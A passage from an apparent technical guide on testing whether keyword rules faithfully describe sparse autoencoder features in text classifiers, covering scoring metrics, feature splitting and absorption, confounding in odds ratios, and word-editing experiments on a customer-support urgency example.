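Balanced accuracy, in the last column, is the average of recall and the share of non-firing texts that the rule leaves out. It doesn't change with the firing rate, so it is useful for comparing features that fire at different rates, but it doesn't show whether most of a rule's matches are right.

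If the texts of each kind are drawn at random, a balanced sample gives unbiased estimates of $r$ and $q$, and the formula then gives the precision at the natural rate. But for a feature that fires on 1% of texts, a precision of 90% requires a false-positive rate $q$ of about 0.1%. An analyst who looks at 30 non-firing texts has a better than even chance of seeing no false matches, even if the true rate is 2%.

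When a rule is written in code, the analyst can estimate its precision with less computation. The analyst runs the rule over the whole collection, samples a few hundred of the texts it matches, and runs the model on only those. The precision estimate is the share of sampled texts that make the feature fire.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied features of Gemma-2-2b that respond to the first letter of a word. A rule for the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on all the test tokens was only 0.55. The held-out sample had a fixed number of tokens from each group, which favoured broad descriptions. Across letters, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 on such samples, while "starts with the letter" scored 0.56. On the full test vocabulary, every description they compared scored between 0.55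 and 0.65, a much smaller difference than the samples had suggested.

### The threshold and the strongest activations

All four scores also depend on the firing threshold $\theta$. Suppose the analyst raises $\theta$ until the urgency feature fires on only 60 of the 120 messages, and the rule matches 57 of those. Recall rises from 0.87 to 0.95, but precision falls to 57/130, or 0.44, and IoU falls from 0.71 to 0.43. The 47 messages that moved from hits to false matches still contain "asap" or "right away", and the feature is still active on them, but below the new threshold.

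A higher threshold can also improve the fit. The Space Shuttle feature of Kerrigan and colleagues is weakly active on a news story that contains the verb "shuttled". At a threshold of zero, this story counts as a miss for the phrase "space shuttle", but a higher threshold can exclude it. Neither threshold is the correct one, so it makes sense to report scores at several, such as zero and the 50th and 80th percentiles of the nonzero activations. A rule that fits well only at the highest threshold describes only what the feature responds to most strongly.

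Testing a rule on only the strongest activations, as Friedman and colleagues did for their positive examples, can overstate its recall. If the 20 messages with the highest activations all contain "asap", the rule "asap" has perfect recall on them, but it misses every message that only says "right away". A better test samples texts that activate the feature at every level, from weak to strong.

### How many features have a short rule

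Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a short description fits a randomly chosen feature. They used 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b, with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features each. The inputs were the 168,964 entries in the model's vocabulary made up only of English letters, with or without a leading space. They gave the model one entry at a time, after two example lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T".

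For each feature, Claude Haiku 5.5 received 30 tokens on which the feature fired and 30 on which it didn't. The tokens in the two groups had similar lengths and frequencies, and the groups had similar shares of English words, so these properties alone couldn't separate them. Claude then wrote a rule of at most 20 words or reported no clear pattern. In a separate query, it received only the rule and a set of held-out tokens, and picked out the tokens that satisfied the rule. A rule passed if its balanced accuracy was at least 0.75.

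In a random sample of 150 features, 79% received a rule and 26% had a rule that passed on new tokens, so about two thirds of the rules failed.

The pass mark is also lenient. A rule with a recall of 0.6 would pass even if it wrongly matched 10% of the tokens where the feature doesn't fire. For a feature that fires on 1% of tokens, that rule's precision would be about 6%. But a language model both wrote and applied these rules, and Zhang and colleagues note that it tends to over-generalise from the most salient tokens. Some rules may therefore have failed because Claude wrote or applied them badly, and a search over boolean formulas might have found better ones. The figure also can't be extended to classifiers of whole texts, because isolated tokens can activate lexical features but not features for a topic or a tone.

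In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) surveyed features on ordinary text. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, each with 65,536 features. One, BatchTopK, encodes each token separately. Another, Mean-Chunk, averages the activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens and encodes the average.

From each autoencoder they drew 1,000 features at random and showed a language model ten strong activations per feature, all from different documents. The model, which didn't know which autoencoder a feature came from, sorted features into three levels:

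- At level 0, no reusable rule covers at least six of the ten texts.
- At level 1, a single surface rule explains at least eight of them. Surface rules include exact words, fixed phrases, names, punctuation, markup and local syntax.
- At level 2, one concept of meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six.

A feature passed as semantic if it reached level 2 and no surface rule was sufficient by itself. The pass rate was 17.2% with BatchTopK and 34.8% with Mean-Chunk. At most 82.8% of BatchTopK features and 65.2% of Mean-Chunk features therefore have a sufficient surface rule. The real shares are lower by an unknown amount, because the features that failed include those with no reusable rule at all.

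"Sufficient" is also a weak requirement in this census, because a rule only has to cover eight of ten strong activations, a recall of 0.8 at the top of the feature's range. The judge saw no texts on which the feature was inactive, so the test did not measure precision. The rule "contains a comma" could cover all ten texts and also match most of the collection. The comparison between the two autoencoders is more informative than either figure alone, since the same judge assessed both with the same rubric. It suggests that features are less tied to surface patterns when the autoencoder encodes a passage rather than a token. If that holds for classifiers, keyword rules should fit less well when an analyst trains the autoencoder on one summary vector per text, as Le Bail and colleagues did.

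### Features that read context

Some features fit no keyword rule because they respond to what a passage describes rather than to specific words. Wang and colleagues give the example of backtracking, which means revising a plan after meeting an obstacle. A rule based on the word "wait" would miss the backtracking in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" and would wrongly match "Please wait by the entrance".

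To test whether features detect reasoning or only its familiar cue words, researchers had a language model write passages containing five kinds of reasoning, then picked the feature in each autoencoder that best detected each kind. They set each feature's cutoff so that at most 5% of ordinary web documents exceeded it. The language model then rewrote the held-out passages to keep the reasoning but remove the cue words.

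On the rewritten backtracking passages, the Mean-Chunk feature still exceeded its cutoff in 66% of cases, compared with less than 5% for the features from the two token-level autoencoders. A list of cue words would therefore describe much of what the token-level features detect fairly well, but it would describe the Mean-Chunk feature poorly. The gap is large partly because the rewriting removed the words that had activated the token-level features.

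Context can also matter in ways that have little to do with meaning. The "b" feature in Gemma-2-2b misses many Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-", apparently because the model encodes their first letter weakly. A spelling rule can't predict these misses, so the analyst would have to notice that the false matches share a language.

### Features that split or absorb a concept

A rule can also fail because the autoencoder's features don't divide up text the way people's concepts do. For each letter and autoencoder, Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. In only 5% of cases did at least 70% of the tokens the feature fired on also start with the letter. In 55% of cases, the feature fired on nearly all the tokens starting with the letter, but its total was 2.7 times the number of such tokens. The "b" feature,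 for example, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". Many of the extra tokens have the letter in second place, and Zhang and colleagues describe the typical feature as "the letter near the start". The rule "starts with b" has high precision for such a feature but misses more than half of the tokens the feature fires on.

In a wider autoencoder, several narrow features often divide up the range of one broader feature. Researchers call this feature splitting. Zhang and colleagues took the letter features of an autoencoder with about 4,000 features and looked for their fragments in one with about 65,000 features and the same sparsity. The median letter had 579 fragments, which together covered 75% of the original range.

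Feature splitting lowers a rule's precision. Suppose one feature fires on "asap" in complaints about outages and another on "asap" in questions about invoices. The rule "asap" has high recall for each feature, but around half of its matches are texts where only the other feature fires. An analyst who scores the rule against one feature at a time will discard it, even though it would fit well if scored against both together ("either feature fires").

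The tokens on which two features both fire are sometimes easier to describe than either feature alone. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of features that fired together far more often than chance. For 31% of the pairs, a short rule described the shared tokens with an F1 above 0.7. In one pair, a feature for ancient peoples and places and a feature for words meaning "outdated" both fired on words such as "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity".

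Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general feature does not activate on some texts that fit its pattern, because a more specific feature activates instead. In one of the Gemma autoencoders, feature 3477 responds roughly to an "s" near the start of a token, and feature 2108 responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token. On "stasis", feature 3477 has an activation of zero and feature 2108 has an activation of 24.5. Feature 3477 misses 682 of the test tokens that start with "s", and feature 2108 absorbs 306 of those.

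For the rule "starts with s", every absorbed token is a false match. A search would probably add AND NOT "st", which would improve the fit. But the new term would describe how the autoencoder divides tokens among its features, and the model may treat "stasis" like any other word that starts with "s". In the support rule, by contrast, the term NOT "no rush" might reflect something the classifier has learned about the phrase. The scores don't show which explanation applies to a given term.

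A TopK autoencoder keeps only the $K$ highest scores on each token, so it can drop a feature whose score was positive. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens where the specific feature fired and the general one didn't. With $K = 20$, the general feature's score was still positive in 85% to 96% of cases, against 2% to 12% for a random feature. So the encoder had responded to the letter, but other features scored higher and displaced the general one. An analyst who finds positive scores on a rule's false matches should suspect the same. The risk may be considerable in the autoencoder of Kerrigan and colleagues, which keeps only eight features per token.

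In the TopK autoencoders, absorption was less common when more features were active. In the widest ones, it affected 22% to 32% of a letter's tokens with 20 to 40 active features, counting only tokens whose first letter could be read from the model's activations. With 160 or more active features, it affected at most 2.4% in every TopK autoencoder. With 640, however, the main feature for a letter fired on at least half of the tokens of about nine letters, so no rule about one letter could fit it. Across all the autoencoders, absorption explained only 19% of the tokens that a letter's feature missed.

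### Inserting the keywords

Every score so far compares a rule with a feature on existing texts. In these texts, "asap" appears alongside other signs of urgency, so a feature that responds to those signs can match the rule almost as well as one that responds to "asap" itself. To test whether the words themselves activate the feature, an experimenter can insert them into texts unrelated to urgency.

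*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* applies this test to features that look like signs of step-by-step reasoning. The experiments used six open-weight models, including Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-4B and a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained for reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, the researchers selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between worked-out reasoning and ordinary web text.

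They then listed the tokens and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly, and inserted a few of them into web text. Some versions put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or swapped them for random words. Others inserted two-word or three-word phrases, or a token with the words that usually come before it. The outcome was the change in the feature's average peak activation, expressed in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$):

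$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{injected}} - \bar{a}_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Between 45% and 90% of the features per configuration showed a statistically significant increase of at least 0.2. The detailed results for 14 of the configurations, which cover the three models named above, add up as follows:

| Effect of the inserted words | Features out of 1,400 | Range per 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
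| Large ($d \geq 0.8$) | 614 (44%) | 23 to 66 |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 (12%) | 6 to 16 |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 (18%) | 14 to 25 |
| Negligible or not significant | 364 (26%) | 10 to 55 |

(Some features may count twice, since the two datasets share models and layers.)

The headline range includes very small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a random text with the inserted words activates the feature more strongly than a random text without them 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. At a $d$ of 0.8, the figure would be 71%. A keyword rule predicts whether a feature crosses a threshold, and a shift in average activation doesn't show how often that happens. The 44% of features with large effects is more relevant to a keyword rule, but even these features don't necessarily fire whenever the words appear.

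The baseline was web text without insertions. The insertions raised the activation above this baseline, but some of the increase could come from breaking up a sentence with stray words. Inserting equally common words that don't activate the feature would measure how much. The researchers also classified each feature by whichever insertion method had the strongest effect, which pushes the counts up somewhat.

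If inserting the keywords makes a feature fire, they are sufficient to activate it, but the feature may also respond to other things. To show that it responds only to the keywords, an experimenter has to remove them from texts that activate it, keep the meaning the same, and find that the feature no longer fires.

The study did this only for features on which insertion had little effect. Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern for each feature, wrote texts that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning texts that had activated the feature most. A text without reasoning counted against the feature if its activation reached half of the highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted against it if its activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features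 tested was judged to be a genuine reasoning feature.

This is a very strict standard. A few counterexamples from a search designed to find them show that a feature isn't a perfect detector of reasoning, but they don't give its error rate on ordinary text, where it might still be right most of the time. The study also doesn't establish that the features with large insertion effects respond to the keywords alone, because it left those features out of the paraphrasing stage.

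The researchers say they don't treat lexical patterns and reasoning as opposites, because the two "are often coupled". They also allow that a feature may respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or that a model may spread reasoning over many features.

They offer a simple model of why an autoencoder would favour the cue. In it, an activation is $h = a v_1 + b g$, where the direction $v_1$ stands for a word like "wait", which always looks the same, and $g$ stands for everything else about the reasoning, spread at random over $k - 1$ other directions. If all the directions are at right angles to each other, the sparsity penalty shrinks the size of the component along each direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets any component smaller than that to zero. With $a = b = 1$, 100 other directions and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. The other components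 are typically around 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.2, so most become zero and together they keep only about 1% of their squared length.

The conclusion depends on reasoning having no compact direction of its own. If it had one, the penalty would affect it in the same way as the word. A classifier may well have learned such a direction for topics such as sport or billing, so the model doesn't imply that all features are keyword detectors.

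The same method works for the support rule. The analyst takes 500 messages that contain none of the rule's words and don't make the feature fire, and adds "asap" to each. To a second copy of each message, she adds "Tuesday" as a control. Suppose the feature fires on 430 of the messages with "asap" and 10 of those with "Tuesday". Adding "asap" is then usually enough to make the feature fire.

Next she rewrites the 104 messages that both match the rule and activate the feature, replacing "asap" and "right away" with wording such as "at the first opportunity". If the feature still fires on 40 of them, it also responds to other expressions of haste, so the rule covers only part of its range. Finally, she adds "no rush" to the original 104. If the feature stops firing on most of them, the NOT term describes a real effect of the phrase on the feature, though another feature may have taken its place.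 None of these edits requires looking at the classifier's prediction, which may or may not change with the feature.

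## Why a rule that predicts the label may not be one the model uses

The support rule, ("asap" OR "right away") AND NOT "no rush", matches 130 of the 1,000 messages. Staff labelled 93 of those urgent, along with 207 of the other 870. So 72% of the matching messages are urgent, against 24% of the rest. These percentages would be the same whether or not the classifier looks for these words, because they are calculated only from the messages and the staff labels.

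### The odds ratio

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule matches | 93 | 37 | 130 |
| Rule doesn't match | 207 | 663 | 870 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The odds of "urgent" are the number of urgent messages divided by the number of non-urgent ones. The odds ratio divides the odds when the rule matches by the odds when it doesn't:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{93/37}{207/663} = \frac{2.51}{0.31} = 8.05$$

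An odds ratio of 1 means the rule has no link to the label, and a value below 1 means matching messages are urgent less often than others. The odds ratio here is 8, but matching messages are urgent three times as often as others (72% against 24%), not eight times.

Researchers like the odds ratio because it stays roughly the same when the mix of labels changes. Randomly removing nine tenths of the non-urgent messages would raise the share of matching messages that are urgent from 72% to about 96%, but the odds ratio would still be about 8.

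### Ruling out chance

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a table like this arises by luck. Suppose the 300 urgent labels fell on the 1,000 messages at random. The probability that exactly $a$ of them land on the 130 matching messages is

$$P(a) = \frac{\binom{300}{a}\binom{700}{130-a}}{\binom{1000}{130}}$$

The expected number is 39. The p-value is the total probability of 93 or more, which is less than one in a billion billion.

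Rare rules are harder to judge. Suppose another rule matches only five messages, four of them urgent. Its odds ratio is 9.4, higher than the support rule's, and its p-value is 0.03. That p-value looks acceptable for a single test, but if an analyst tries 500 similar rules that have no real link to urgency, about 15 will have a p-value at least that low by chance.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure corrects for this. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

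$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

and keeps the $k$ rules with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a share $\alpha$ of the rules kept are then false discoveries. With 500 tests and $\alpha = 0.05$, a p-value of 0.03 only passes if at least 300 rules have p-values that low. The older Bonferroni correction is stricter. It requires every p-value to be below $\alpha/m$, here 0.0001, which limits the chance of even one false discovery.

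Ravuru and Srivastava tested 172 rules against three labels for MNLI, for a total of 516 tests. Without a correction, as many as 26 could pass at the 5% level by chance. They applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to one part of the data, then retested the surviving rules on the other part. A rule had to be significant and exceed a minimum odds ratio in both parts.

Testing on held-out data helps catch rules that match the label only by chance, but that data comes from the same collection as the data used to pick the rules. If customers who report outages tend to write "asap", they will do so in both.

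### Splitting the messages by outage

Suppose the analyst now sorts the messages by whether they mention an outage:

| | Urgent, rule matches | Urgent, rule doesn't match | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions an outage | 90 of 100 (90%) | 135 of 150 (90%) | 1 |
| Doesn't mention one | 3 of 30 (10%) | 72 of 720 (10%) | 1 |
| All messages | 93 of 130 (72%) | 207 of 870 (24%) | 8.05 |

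Within each group, the rule has no link to urgency. The overall odds ratio is 8.05 only because 77% of the matching messages mention an outage, compared with 17% of the others. Whether a message mentions an outage is a confounder.

The direction of the link can even reverse within each group, which is known as Simpson's paradox. If only 80 of the 100 matching outage messages and 2 of the 30 other matching messages were urgent, matching messages would be less likely to be urgent in both groups (odds ratios of 0.44 and 0.64), but the overall odds ratio would still be 5.5.

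The split doesn't rule out that the classifier uses "asap". Customers describe outages in many ways, such as "nothing loads" or "we're locked out", and the classifier may fail to recognise some of them. For those messages, "asap" is a useful hint, so the classifier may well have learned to rely on it. The analyst can only find out by changing the word and checking whether the prediction changes.

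Splitting also requires the analyst to think of outages. The real confounder could equally be message length, customer type or time of day.

### The argument, premise by premise

Someone who has a feature, a rule and a labelled dataset might reason like this:

1. The rule fits the feature.
2. The rule predicts the label.
3. The feature predicts the classifier's output.
4. Therefore the classifier uses the words in the rule.

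All three premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

A rule's good fit doesn't show that its words activate the feature, which may instead respond to other signs of urgency that appear alongside "asap". If the feature responds to an impatient tone, a classifier that uses the feature is responding to that tone.

The link between the rule and the label doesn't depend on the classifier, so it was the same for BERT and RoBERTa. The odds ratio would be 8.05 even for a classifier that returns 0.3 for every message.

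A feature can predict the classifier's output without contributing to it. The classifier that responds only to "down" still represents "asap" in its early layers, because the underlying language model learned that word before anyone trained it on support messages, and an autoencoder trained on those layers finds a feature for it. Customers who write "asap" often write "down" too, so the classifier's average probability of "urgent" is higher when the feature fires, even though setting the feature to zero would not change the output.

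### Messages where the rule and the label disagree

A better screen uses the classifier's mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava take only the texts whose correct label is *not* the one the rule points to, and compare how often the classifier wrongly predicts that label with and without a match. Suppose the support classifier gives these results on the 700 non-urgent messages:

| Non-urgent messages | Classifier predicts "urgent" | Rate |
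| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule matches | 14 of 37 | 38% |
| Rule doesn't match | 53 of 663 | 8% |

The difference is about six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is better evidence than the odds ratio because it involves the classifier's own predictions. The comparison also holds the label fixed, so the classifier can't score well on the screen just by being right about urgent messages.

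But the messages may still differ in other ways. Of the 37 matching messages, 10 mention an outage, compared with only 15 of the 663 others. Suppose the classifier predicts "urgent" for every message about an outage:

| Non-urgent messages | Rule matches | Rule doesn't match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions an outage | 10 of 10 | 15 of 15 |
| Doesn't mention one | 4 of 27 | 38 of 648 |
| All | 14 of 37 | 53 of 663 |

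Outages then account for 10 of the 14 mistakes on matching messages. The remaining difference, 15% versus 6%, depends on four messages, and a count that high would come up by chance about 8% of the time. A classifier that doesn't respond to "asap" at all could easily pass this screen.

Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes may also be errors in the labels. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had three large language models judge 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset that labels sentences as grammatical or not. The majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. The language models will have made mistakes too, and an earlier check with native speakers found 13% disagreement. If staff mislabeled a few urgent messages containing "asap", the classifier would be right to mark them as urgent, but the screen would count those predictions as wrong.

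Ravuru and Srivastava use the screen only to avoid running edits on rules that have little chance of being confirmed, and they warn that confounding could explain a positive result. On MNLI, all ten rules passed the screen for both BERT and RoBERTa, but the edits later confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

### Tools that look for associations

Kerrigan and colleagues built a tool called SAEfarer for exploring the features of a text classifier. For each feature, it counts every combination of predicted and true label among the texts that activate the feature. The user can then rank thousands of features by measures such as the share of their texts that the classifier labels Business when the true label is Sci/Tech. Another view groups texts by how strongly the feature activates and shows the average probability of each label. For the sports-statistics feature, the probability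 of Sports is high at every level of activation.

Five PhD students who work on interpretability each spent 30 minutes exploring the news classifier with the tool. They generally found the rankings helpful but had trouble with features with high error rates. The tool showed only a few words around each activation, so they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Most of them also wanted to see all the features that fire on a given text, which would help them spot confounders.

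SAEfarer is good for finding features worth testing, but it ranks them by percentage. Unless the user filters out rare features, one that fires on three texts, all of them Sports, ranks above one that fires on 1,000 texts, 970 of them Sports. The rankings and probability plots also show only correlations. They would look the same whether the classifier uses an "asap" feature or the feature merely fires on the same messages as "down".

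Other tools leave out the classifier. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) train an autoencoder on texts such as headlines and select the features that predict an outcome such as clicks. They then have a language model describe each feature in words, and they rightly present these descriptions as hypotheses about the data.

With thousands of features, some will predict the label by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with a method called knockoffs. For each feature, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other features, but it doesn't use the labels to do so. A regression then predicts the label from the originals and the copies together. Each feature's score is the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its copy's:

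$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a feature adds nothing to what the others already predict, its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of scores below $-t$ is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have scores above $t$. The method picks the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a small text-generating model, using 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. Of the 512 most active features, 129 scored above the threshold of 0.158, so at most 11 could have scored below −0.158.

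Knockoffs have an advantage over testing rules one at a time because the regression accounts for the other features. In the support example, if one feature fires on outages and another on "asap", the "asap" feature adds nothing to the prediction and the method will usually reject it. This only works if the outage feature is among those tested, and Enkhbayar tested 512 of 32,768 features.

The guarantee also assumes that the activations follow a normal distribution, which is a poor fit because most of them are zero. For example, the feature with the third-highest score was active on only 5% of the sentences.

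Enkhbayar's experiment doesn't support the paper's claim that the method can tell genuine computational features from spurious patterns. People supplied the labels, and Pythia wasn't classifying anything. The selected features carry information about sentiment, but the experiment didn't test whether a model uses that information. Replacing the labels with a classifier's predictions would come closer to testing this, but the result would still be an association.

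### Two cues that predict equally well

In the outage example, one cue explained the labels better than the other. If two cues predict the labels equally well, nothing in the training data shows which one a classifier will learn. In a 2026 experiment, researchers created this situation with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. In one case, every training text was either Spanish code or English prose, so the language and the type of text both predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the trained model on Spanish prose and English code, and it classified them by language.

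They did this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 cues. The results were consistent enough to give each cue a strength, like a chess rating. The difference in strength predicted which cue the model would follow in 92% of the pairs not used to calculate the strengths. Language was one of the strongest cues, and lying was one of the weakest.

However, the strengths depended on the kind of classifier. The researchers fine-tuned models, retraining all their weights for the task, and also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input. The strengths for the two kinds had a rank correlation of only 0.63. Probes mostly followed whichever cue changed the average activation more. Fine-tuned models were much more sensitive to some cues than one would expect from the activations, especially to cues the researchers had inserted mechanically, such as a single "walnut"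 somewhere in the passage.

Two classifiers can learn from the same texts, with the same odds ratios for every rule, and still use different cues. When two cues had similar strengths, retraining the same model on the same data sometimes changed which one it used. In about 40% of these near-ties, the model used neither cue and predicted the same label for nearly every text.

This suggests that the sparse autoencoder feature whose activation differs most between two labels isn't necessarily the one a fine-tuned classifier depends on.

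Cues in real data rarely coincide perfectly, and in this experiment, adding counterexamples pushed the classifiers towards the weaker cue. The work is also fairly rough, since AI systems ran most of the experiments and nobody reviewed their code in detail. According to the write-up, the overall story has about an 80% chance of being right, and at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong.

### Would counting words work just as well?

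An analyst can compute the odds ratio of every word in the support messages without an autoencoder. If the features provide only association, counting words may seem simpler.

There is some evidence that features carry more information about labels than word counts do. Gallifant and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from Google's Gemma 2 models for tasks such as spotting toxic comments and harmful prompts. These classifiers often beat ones trained on TF-IDF, a word count that gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. They also often beat classifiers trained directly on the models' activations.

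The comparison with activations was uneven because the features covered every token in a text, while the activations covered only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues measured the effect of this difference in an evaluation on 113 tasks, which Peng and colleagues cite. When both methods used only the last token, feature-based classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. When only the features covered all tokens, this rose to 19.6% (on a sample of 60 datasets). When both methods could use all tokens, it fell to 8.7%.

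That criticism doesn't affect the comparison with word counts, which already cover the whole text. But Gallifant and colleagues trained new classifiers on the features. These classifiers use the features by construction, so their accuracy doesn't show what an existing classifier uses.

Features can also point to cues that people might not think to count. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets contains texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature separated the two quite well, scoring a random text of one kind above a random text of the other kind 82% of the time. It mainly responded to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Many word-count tools drop punctuation and would have missed this. In another dataset, the best single feature for recognising headlines from Obama's presidency responded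 to strings of numbers.

The researchers point out, though, that they could have found the full stop without an autoencoder. They ran an ordinary classifier, trained on activations, over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation.

Lists of single words can also miss compound patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava compared their rules with the ten words most strongly associated with the labels in a dataset of toxic comments. All ten words were insults, whereas the rules included terms for six of the eight groups of people that the dataset's creators had marked as sensitive, such as religious groups. In one method for making the classifier fairer, the rules raised accuracy on the worst-served group to 71.8%, versus 68.2% for single words that had passed the same statistical tests, but the single words did better in another method.

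On some tasks, then, features and compound rules suggest candidates that counts of single words miss.

### Is every single word suspect?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in language understanding, any link between a single word and a label is spurious. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually positive, but a competent reader judges the whole text because the word also appears in negated or sarcastic sentences. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single word by itself carries any information about the label.

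Real datasets don't meet this standard, and Gardner and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Imagine a writer who produces examples for two equally common labels. Whenever a certain word turns up with the "wrong" label, the writer throws the example away with probability $r$ and starts again. Among the examples with that word, the share with the "right" label becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, this is 67% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

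One analysis of SNLI tested whether each word occurred with any of the three labels more than a third of the time, with a Bonferroni correction for all 28,000 words. A word that occurs 100 times needs to appear with one label about 57% of the time to count as biased, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%, so very common words also count as biased. The words "for" and "to" had the strongest evidence of a link to "neutral".

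They also checked whether these biases affect a model by giving single-word inputs to a classifier trained on SNLI. For the 50 words with the strongest evidence of a link to "entailment", the average probability of that label was 14.7 percentage points higher than for the 50 with the weakest. The difference was 12.5 points for "contradiction" and 7.9 for "neutral". This comes closer to testing reliance than an odds ratio does, because only the word changes. But the researchers acknowledge that a classifier may treat a lone word very differently from the same word in a sentence.

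Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that treating all links between words and labels alike hides an important difference. If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. But changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the sushi was amazing" leaves the sentiment the same, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. The link with "pizza" will probably disappear in reviews by people with other tastes, while the link with "amazing" would disappear only if the word changed its meaning.

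The reverse can happen too: a word can matter without having any link to the label. Take these four sentences, all equally common:

| Sentence | Sentiment |
| --- | --- |
| The pizza was delicious. | positive |
| The pizza wasn't delicious. | negative |
| The pizza was disappointing. | negative |
| The pizza wasn't disappointing. | positive |

In the four sentences that combine "was" or "wasn't" with "delicious" or "disappointing", every word occurs equally often in positive and negative sentences, so every single-word rule has an odds ratio of 1. A classifier that gets all four right must use both the verb and the adjective, since changing either one reverses the sentiment. An analyst who discards every word with an odds ratio near 1 would therefore discard the words this classifier needs. The compound rule ("was" AND "delicious") OR ("wasn't" AND "disappointing") predicts the label perfectly,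 but a beam search could miss it, as it could miss "call" AND "today".

Real text is almost never this balanced, so nearly every word will have some link to the label. Eisenstein concludes that statistics alone can't identify the harmful links, and that someone has to use knowledge of the task. In his example, swapping the actors' names in a film review shouldn't change its sentiment, even though some actors appear in better films. For the support messages, the company might decide that a mention of an outage should affect urgency but a customer's name never should.

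## Editing the words and watching the prediction

To find out whether the support classifier relies on "asap", the analyst can take the word out of a message, run the classifier again and compare the two probabilities. For a text $x$, an edited copy $x'$ and a label $y$, the shift is

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x)$$

A fall from 0.90 to 0.55, for instance, is a shift of −35 percentage points. The odds ratio compared messages that match the rule with other messages, which mentioned outages less often. The original and edited messages report the same problem, so an outage can't account for the shift. But an edit can change more than the words in the rule, and how much more depends on the kind of edit.

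### Four kinds of edit

The first three edits below start from "The printer has jammed, please call me asap", and the last starts from "Can you resend the March invoice?" (The probabilities of "urgent" are invented.)

| Edit | Message after the edit | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | The printer has jammed, please call me. | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Substitution | The printer has jammed, please call me tomorrow. | 0.62 | 0.24 |
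| Rewriting | The printer has jammed and I need a call at the first opportunity. | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Insertion | Can you resend the March invoice asap? | 0.08 | 0.21 |

Deletion leaves every other word in place, but it shortens the message and can leave an odd sentence. For example, "We need it done right away or not at all" becomes "We need it done or not at all". A classifier that rarely saw such sentences in training may change its output because the wording is odd.

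Substitution keeps the length and usually the grammar, but the new word also affects the prediction. Part of the fall to 0.24 may come from "tomorrow", which suggests that the customer can wait. Averaging over several replacements makes the result depend less on any one of them.

Rewriting the message without "asap" but with the same meaning is a narrower test of whether the classifier depends on the word itself or on the haste it expresses. The predicted probability barely drops after the rewrite, so this classifier seems to recognise haste in other wordings. The drawback is that a rewrite changes many words at once.

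Deletion, substitution and rewriting test whether the words are necessary, meaning that the probability would be lower without them. Insertion tests whether they are sufficient to raise the probability of a message that lacked them. A word can pass one test and fail the other. "The whole site is down, call me asap" may stay at 0.97 without "asap" because the outage is enough by itself, even though inserting "asap" into the invoice message raises its probability. If a classifier responds only to "call" and "today" together, removing either word lowers the probability, but inserting "today" into a message without "call" has no effect.

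For a compound rule, the analyst has to edit the message until the whole rule stops matching. If the rule accepts either "asap" or "right away", a message containing both still matches after she deletes one. She can also stop the match by adding "no rush", which tests the rule's NOT term.

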